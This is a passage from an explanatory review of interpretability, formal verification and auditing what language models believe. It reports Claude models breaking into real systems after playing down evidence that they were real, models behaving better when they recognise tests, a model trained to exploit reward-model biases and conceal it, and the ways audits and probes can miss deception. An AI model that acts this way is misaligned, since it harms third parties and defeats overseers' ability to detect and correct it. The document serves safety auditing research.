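3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
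4. It certifies every pair for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. If the lead is 10 and the real scores can reduce it by at most 6, the right answer still wins by at least 4.

A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because step 3 compares the idealised network with the real weights.

Across 100 trained networks, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The matrix explanation treats the ReLU step as a black box, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

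The failures came from 45 of the 100 networks, which departed from the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for all of the overall average of 50.4%. So the verifier detected that the explanation did not fit some networks, which could not be seen from their accuracy.

The dispute ended partly in agreement. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights connecting an input to a neuron fit their description if and only if they have both properties that the earlier groups had noticed. Both groups had described single neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The new explanation also shows why networks in the 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs only 5 points and 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100.

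A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the verifier may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may be more pessimistic than necessary. In this case, a good guarantee was strong evidence for an explanation, but passing an intervention test was only weak evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets, the results still supported the coset explanation.

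### Guarantees for parts of language models

The proofs about permutations and largest numbers required researchers to work out each mechanism by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction from layer to layer and limits its error by

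εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + dₗ,

where εₗ is the error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and dₗ is the new error that arises there. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit after 12 layers is about 41. If every layer halved differences, the limit would never exceed 0.02.

For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the guarantee was informative for a single block but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that makes one feature dominate each neuron. In the model's second layer, the dominant features alone preserved 63% of the benefit of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. This training should make shorter proofs easier, but it has not yet produced a guarantee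 for a full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, limit the inputs instead. They take a sentence and a region of activations around it that represents paraphrases. They prove that within this region, the output of a readable stand-in, such as a transcoder, never differs from the original's output by more than δ. They also search for the largest difference they can find, so the true maximum lies between that difference and δ.

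In GPT-2, the gap grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff think it rules out meaningful interpretation. The largest differences they found grew along with the proved limits, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced its proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest under paraphrase. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

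Existing verifiers can't follow a region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new region at each layer. Their proofs cover everything inside a region but don't show that every paraphrase falls there. A transcoder with thousands of features is also far too large to be a short law. Their method does offer the right form of statement for an extracted formula, one that gives an error limit for a stated set of inputs.

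### Proofs about an unfamiliar game

It is easiest to study whether a law is true of the world when the world is a computer game, because researchers can check the game's program. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on the language model Claude learn games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players aren't told the rules or the goals. The agent writes down the rules after playing. They are not extracted from Claude's weights, and the experiment doesn't show whether Claude's activations follow them.

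The agent writes its guesses about the rules as small Python programs and checks them against every move it has recorded. It must correct or withdraw any guess that fails before it can continue playing. It then merges related rules and translates the result into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins when every slot holds a tile of its own colour. The agent began with 11 rules for four kinds of button and replaced them with a single rule: every button only rearranges tiles. Under this rule, the number of tiles of each colour never changes. When the researchers recoloured the only yellow tile, the agent could prove that no sequence of moves, however long, would put a yellow tile in the yellow slot.

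For games with a limited budget of moves, the agent looks for a function V that gives every state w a number. V must be at most 0 in any winning state, and for every legal action a that leads from w to w′ it must satisfy

V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′).

Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that its total cost is at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting state. For example, for the walker on a line of five positions, let V = 5 − s, where s is the position, and let each move have a cost of 1. V is 4 at position 1 and no move lowers it by more than 1, so no sequence of three moves from there can reach position 5.

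#### How well the rules fitted the games

The agent completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and its models had a median of ten rules per game. Lean replayed a winning sequence for every level. To test the rules beyond recorded play, Pan and colleagues froze them and tried new situations in three games. In the first, the rules predicted the next layout correctly in all 4,160 cases with altered boards. In the second, they rejected all 4,031 moves made after the researchers changed how the game worked. In the third, they accepted 99.5% to 99.9% of valid moves, compared with 67% to 70% before the agent merged and simplified its rules.

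#### Valid proofs with wrong answers

Pan and colleagues then altered two levels of another game so that winning would require at least 19 units in one and 36 in the other, but gave the agent only 18 and 35. The agent played each level three times and proved in every run that it could not win. The proofs were valid, but in two runs the agent overestimated the minimum, at 20 units instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. In the first case, it had missed a way of collecting fuel. In the second, it thought a shot had failed because of its limited range, when terrain had blocked it.

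The researchers told the agent only that a lower-cost win existed. It played again, corrected both rules and proved the right costs. The researchers counted some answers as correct even though they were one unit too high, because the winning move has zero cost and the agent could not observe this in a level it could not win.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, using ordinary coding tools, produced no such proofs in 12 runs. But they had to justify their answers and could choose how, while only Pan and colleagues' agent had a procedure and a template for Lean proofs, so the setup explains part of the difference. The mistakes are more informative. On the first level, Astra found a route with a cost of 22 and assumed that no route had a lower cost.

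Writing out the proof also helped to locate false rules. Pan and colleagues put one false rule into a correct model and asked Claude to find a move that the model predicted wrongly. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts without help and in 29 when it had a list of the rules the proof depended on. Telling it which rule was false raised the number of successes only to 30.

#### From the model to the game

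A proof that the agent's model can't be won within a given budget also holds for the real game if the model can reproduce every winning sequence that needs the smallest budget, even if the model is wrong about everything else. If the real game could be won within the budget, such a sequence would also win in the model, which contradicts the proof. Pan and colleagues checked conditions of this kind by exhaustively searching the game's program and extended five of the six proofs to the game itself.

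That last step isn't possible for planets or dark matter, because nobody has the program. Scientists can test a law's predictions but can't list every transition. Even in games, correct predictions on a sample may not be enough. Pan and colleagues cite a case in which a learned model predicted every sampled move correctly, but the player using it still lost because the model lacked one important rule.

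### Replacing networks with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to convert what networks learn into verified code has a large advantage over explaining networks, because the code does not have to match the network if people run the code instead of the network. Even if the network made mistakes or contained a hidden backdoor, the code would still have to meet its specification. The code could also be long, because a proof checker can work through millions of lines that no person would read.

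No one has to trust the system that writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models especially well because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid attempt and the model can try again.

In 2023, the cost of writing proofs was a serious objection to the proposal. It has since fallen dramatically:

- Theorem's *lf-lean*, from a company that works on formal verification, describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean, with proof that the translations are correct. This took about two days of human work instead of an estimated 2.75 years.
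- Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.
- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the length of the proofs in the title.

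These projects started from existing code or mathematics. The proposal also requires turning what a network has learned into code, which remains the biggest obstacle. MIPS did this for only about half of its small test tasks, and nobody has extracted even a language model's arithmetic as a complete program. An AI system can instead write new code by studying how something behaves, as Pan and colleagues' agent did for games with about ten rules. But this is no evidence that anyone could replace a general-purpose language model in the same way.

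Making proofs easier to write also helps much less if people keep the network, because a proof must still cover the same number of cases. With 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, even a proof of 13 million lines needs some knowledge of the mechanism to cover nearly all the cases at once.

#### What should the code do?

Another objection is that many tasks have no exact specification. "Add two binary numbers" is easy to state formally, but "give safe medical advice" is not. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. In one case it discusses, Claude formalised a piece of software and produced 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them did not prove that the rest of the code was correct.

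AI systems can write specifications too, but a proof checker can't tell whether a specification expresses what people meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation would give false assurance. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

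*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no single sound proof system can verify every case, however much computing power is available, because some cases contain more information than the system can handle. This theoretical limit doesn't prevent proofs about a particular program or about a network on a finite set of inputs, where a computer could in principle check every input.

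A partial specification can still be valuable, which is the best reply to the problem of specifications. For example, a program that controls access to a computer can be checked against a rule about who may do what, without a general definition of good behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) accepts that verification can't remove every risk but expects it to secure a large share of the vulnerable components around AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal already looks practical for such components, although programmers can often write the code directly instead of extracting it from a network. The proposal is least convincing for the broad abilities that make language models useful, because nobody has extracted the code for those abilities or written a full specification to check it against.

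## What does this imply for auditing what a model believes?

As long as people run a network itself instead of verified code, someone has to audit it, which includes finding out what the model believes. A series of accidents in 2026 made this a practical question. Claude models were told in cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and in four incidents they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models played down evidence that their surroundings were real.

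The models may have believed they were in a simulation, recognized that the systems were real and attacked anyway, or continued the task without working out whether the systems were real. A transcript could look much the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Clearer signs that a system is real would help a model that mistakes it for a simulation, but not one that attacks systems it knows to be real.

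### What counts as a belief

For an auditor, a useful definition of belief is that the network represents some state of affairs, uses that representation to produce its outputs, and would also use it in new tasks.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a simpler definition based only on behaviour, which counts a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked directly. The paper then checks whether these beliefs are accurate and logically coherent, so that a model that accepts A and "if A then B" also accepts B. Anyone who can question a model can apply this test, but a model that lies consistently would count as believing its lies.

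*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that language models have beliefs because they know things about the world, and knowing something entails believing it. This seems too quick, since people also learn from encyclopedias, which have no beliefs. The paper acknowledges the gap between what a model knows and what people learn by using it, and goes on to ask whether the model has internal states that represent the world. It adds that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken, while someone who only imagines it is not. Language models constantly write fiction and play roles, so an auditor has to determine whether a model's internal record is of what is true or only of what is true in a story.

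Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the idea into four requirements for an internal record of truth, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, the record is mostly right.
- **Coherence.** The record gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it also covers combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
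- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the record works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on the record when it decides what to write.

In their example of use, a model recommends an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers change its internal record of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. This also tests, on a small scale, whether the model acts on a belief in a new task, because nobody asked it about umbrellas directly. But the right response to such a change depends on what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one behave differently with the same beliefs, even though both do better with true ones.

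### What each kind of evidence supports

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model believes it is in a simulation. The table shows what the main kinds of evidence could establish.

| Evidence | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A probe, with suitable controls, tells real settings from simulated ones | The activations carry this information | Whether the model uses it |
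| Changing the record from "simulated" to "real" makes the model stop an attack | The record can affect this decision | Whether the model normally decides this way, and whether it does so elsewhere |
| A short rule predicts the model's choices, with a proved error limit on a stated set of inputs | The rule predicts behaviour within that set | What happens outside the set, and how the model makes the choice |

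A combination of these is much more informative than any one alone. If the same record predicts attacks, and editing it changes both the attacks and what the model writes when someone asks it to warn the system's owner, then all three parts of the definition have some support, but only in the situations the auditor tried.

### Knowing what to look for

An auditor has to decide what a probe should look for before training it, and a slightly wrong choice can make the probe miss information the model has. This happened with the probes for black and white discs in Othello, but anyone could compare their output with the true board and see that they were missing something. An auditor who finds no simple record of an intention to deceive has no known answer to compare with, and so can't tell whether the intention is absent or the probe was trained to look for the wrong thing.

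Labels are another difficulty. To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on these sentences, including "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe could detect any of these instead of truth and get the same score. The properties no longer coincide on disputed or unknown matters, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

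Negating a sentence can be enough to expose the problem. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a set of probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

Checking for coherence can help when nobody knows the answer. No one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's record of truth should mark exactly one of "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence doesn't show which property the probe detects, though, because "true according to most Westerners" can be almost as coherent as "true". The model may also have no single record of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for truth in a model's activations can differ between positive and negated statements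 about the same cities.

### What the model knows and what a person would think

In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a more dangerous version of the same problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The prediction network may encode the fact that the diamond is gone, but people watching the camera feed still see a diamond.

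To find out what information the network holds, its developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" in cases where people can judge the answer. The reporter could learn to translate the network's record into words, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would conclude.

| Situation | Camera shows | Reporter that translates the record | Reporter that simulates a person |
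|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theft | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't favour the translator, because the two reporters differ only where people are fooled. Mistaken labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and mark ten hidden thefts as safe. The simulator matches every label, but the translator doesn't match those ten. Specifying which ten takes about 78 bits, so the translator is preferred on description length only if it is more than about 78 bits shorter than the simulator.

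A program that simulates a person could be short, even though it sounds much longer than the translator, because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may already predict what people would think. The reporter would then only have to read off that prediction. The translator could be the longer program if the network describes the vault in terms that are hard to put into words. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of training strategies and describe a situation in which each could still produce the simulator.

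An auditor can try to tell whether a record inside the network represents where the diamond is or what a viewer believes by editing it. Suppose the auditor finds a candidate record of the diamond's location and changes it from "in the vault" to "stolen" while a picture covers the camera. If the record is about the diamond, the network should predict an empty stand once someone takes the picture away. If it is about what a viewer believes, the edit might change predictions about whether a guard raises the alarm, but not about the stand.

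Like the edits to the Othello board, this test works because the real state has consequences that a viewer's opinion doesn't. But the auditor had to think of the picture to design the test, and the worst cases are when the network represents a kind of tampering that nobody has imagined.

### What a description leaves out

An extracted rule can be right about nearly everything a model does and still miss the behaviour that matters. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. A rule that was right about 99.99% of those transcripts would still be wrong about 14, which could include all three break-ins.

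The choice of inputs can matter as much as accuracy. The first scan missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and no other incident as serious was found.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more random tests an auditor needs to find it. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. Random tests won't reveal misbehaviour that is triggered only by a phrase that never occurs in them. A proof that covers every input in a stated set would catch such a phrase if the set included it. But the compact proofs that exist so far cover small networks, and many of them guarantee accuracy only on average,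 so a model with a guaranteed average of 95% could still give a harmful response to one input in twenty.

Substitution tests have the same weakness when they use only sentence templates and tasks of known structure, as those of McCoy and colleagues do. An auditor usually wants to know what happens when the input doesn't fit a template.

### Concepts that people lack

Even a complete and accurate description might be useless if nobody can understand its terms. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer follow. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. Krenn also thinks that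 tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable parts.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Been Kim of Google DeepMind, tried to directly teach people the concepts of AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts as directions in the network's activations, and kept those that seemed absent from human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied puzzles chosen to illustrate the concepts, without any explanation in words.

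The players got better at solving the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how complete this understanding was. With so few players, practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the experiment suggests that experts can grasp some concepts that have no names.

This would help an auditor less than it helps a chess player. A grandmaster can use a concept without being able to explain it, but an auditor usually has to give reasons that others can check. Newsroom America raises the same difficulty for scientists, who would probably be unhappy with methods they couldn't explain to their colleagues. Chess also has puzzles with answers, and most of what a language model does has no obvious equivalent. A partial substitute would be to show auditors many examples of a concept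 and test whether they can predict the model's behaviour in new cases. An auditor who passed would be predicting the model's outputs as an extracted formula does, and the agreement would be limited as evidence in the same way.

Unfamiliar concepts are a different obstacle from excessive length, which is what makes the Othello network's rules hard to follow.

### Asking the model for its rules

Asking a model what rules it follows would be much easier. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) tested how well the rules a model states predict what it then does. It used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

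Each model received 10 to 12 observations of a world with unfamiliar physics, written in everyday language. In the simplest world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including a pendulum's swing, a cup's temperature and a top's spin.

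The test had four stages:

1. The model wrote down rules that explained the observations, without using words such as "energy" or "friction".
2. It rewrote the rules in a form that someone else could apply.
3. It used them to predict what would happen in new situations.
4. It reviewed its own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. Claude and GPT models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements where they disagreed too often.

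| World | Runs that passed, out of 15 | Runs with an error in the rules or predictions | Of those, runs whose review found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Decay World | 0 | 15 | 10 |

Three more of the F = mv runs failed only because their rules were badly organised. Across the three worlds, 30 runs contained a content error, and the models' reviews missed it in 22 of them.

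Decay World provides the clearest comparison between stated rules and later predictions. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, and 37 also had the right amount. Zhang found that the errors in the other 23 most often came from reverting to ordinary physics and treating energy as the quantity that decays.

In one of the observations, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because the swing shrinks by 1% per second and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy lost 1% per second instead, the swing after 100 seconds would be 6.1 cm, since the square root of 0.37 is about 0.61. The heat in a cup is roughly proportional to its temperature, so applying the 1% loss to energy would leave the cup's rate unchanged. The two systems would then decay at different rates, which contradicts the rule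 the models were supposed to apply.

In three of the Decay World runs, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, the model passed both stages of writing rules and then got at least one prediction wrong, so stating the rules correctly did not guarantee that the model would follow them. In all three runs, the model reported no earlier error in its review. In another run, Gemini failed both writing stages but passed every prediction, perhaps because the predictions didn't depend on the faulty part of its rules.

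The study doesn't show what rules the models followed internally. The session that made the predictions had the rules only as text, so a wrong number means that the model failed to apply written rules, not necessarily that it had misdescribed its earlier reasoning. Evidence about reasoning requires examining the model's activations, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, where they didn't match the model's account of its method.

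An auditor should therefore treat a model's statement of its rules as a hypothesis to check against behaviour, like the rules that Pan and colleagues' agent wrote for video games.

### What audits have achieved

The most direct test of whether internal evidence helps is a 2025 Anthropic exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It then exploited other biases that appeared only in the documents, so it was acting on planted beliefs in new situations.

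Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model without knowing what had been done to it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with reward models. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much examining the model's internals contributed, because the teams with the weights also had the training data.

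Anthropic has also used internal evidence to study whether a model believes it is being tested, a belief that affects every other test. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, published in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activations linked to recognising artificial scenarios, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that part of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that the scenarios were artificial, although suppressing activations can also disturb a model in other ways.

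METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has raised this problem in two reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could reason towards harmful actions "instinctually", in ways that the evaluations would not make obvious. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. It was confident partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its beliefs.

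For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. This text is closer to the model's reasoning than its answers are, but it is still something the model states, and it can leave out steps that happen only in the activations.

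Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument. One of its main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

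Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were unsure that its methods would detect a higher risk.

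Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's written case, working only from the internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change during the process. An audit with full access to the models might find stronger evidence for or against good alignment.

### Does partial extraction help?

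Incomplete descriptions can help auditors because they don't need to understand a whole network to find a fault in it. A feature connected with reward models was a useful clue in the 2025 exercise even though nobody could explain most of the model. Auditors lose some time if a clue is misleading, but they can check it by other means, such as searching the training data or testing the model in a situation where the suspected belief would change its behaviour.

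A search that finds nothing has no such check, and this is where partial extraction can breed false confidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit would detect such an aim half the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the aim exists is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

If the auditors wrongly believe that their methods detect 95% of such aims, they will calculate about 0.6%, roughly a tenth of the real figure. Readable descriptions encourage this mistake, because a formula that explains most of what a network does makes it seem that little is left to find. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may remove the signal it relies on and leave the deception in place.

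Each argument is right about a different use of extraction. The evidence supports using partial extraction to find problems in a model, but gives much less support to using it to certify that a model has none. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly hold that measuring beliefs is an important tool for safety but not sufficient on its own.

The size of the error depends on how often an audit misses something, and researchers can measure that by planting beliefs or aims in models and giving the models to auditors who don't know what to look for. Four teams and one planted aim are too few to estimate a detection rate. Repeating the exercise with many models, including some with nothing planted, would give a better estimate and show how often auditors see problems that aren't there. The estimated detection rate could still be too high, because an aim planted in a few rounds of training may be easier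 to find than one that develops by itself.
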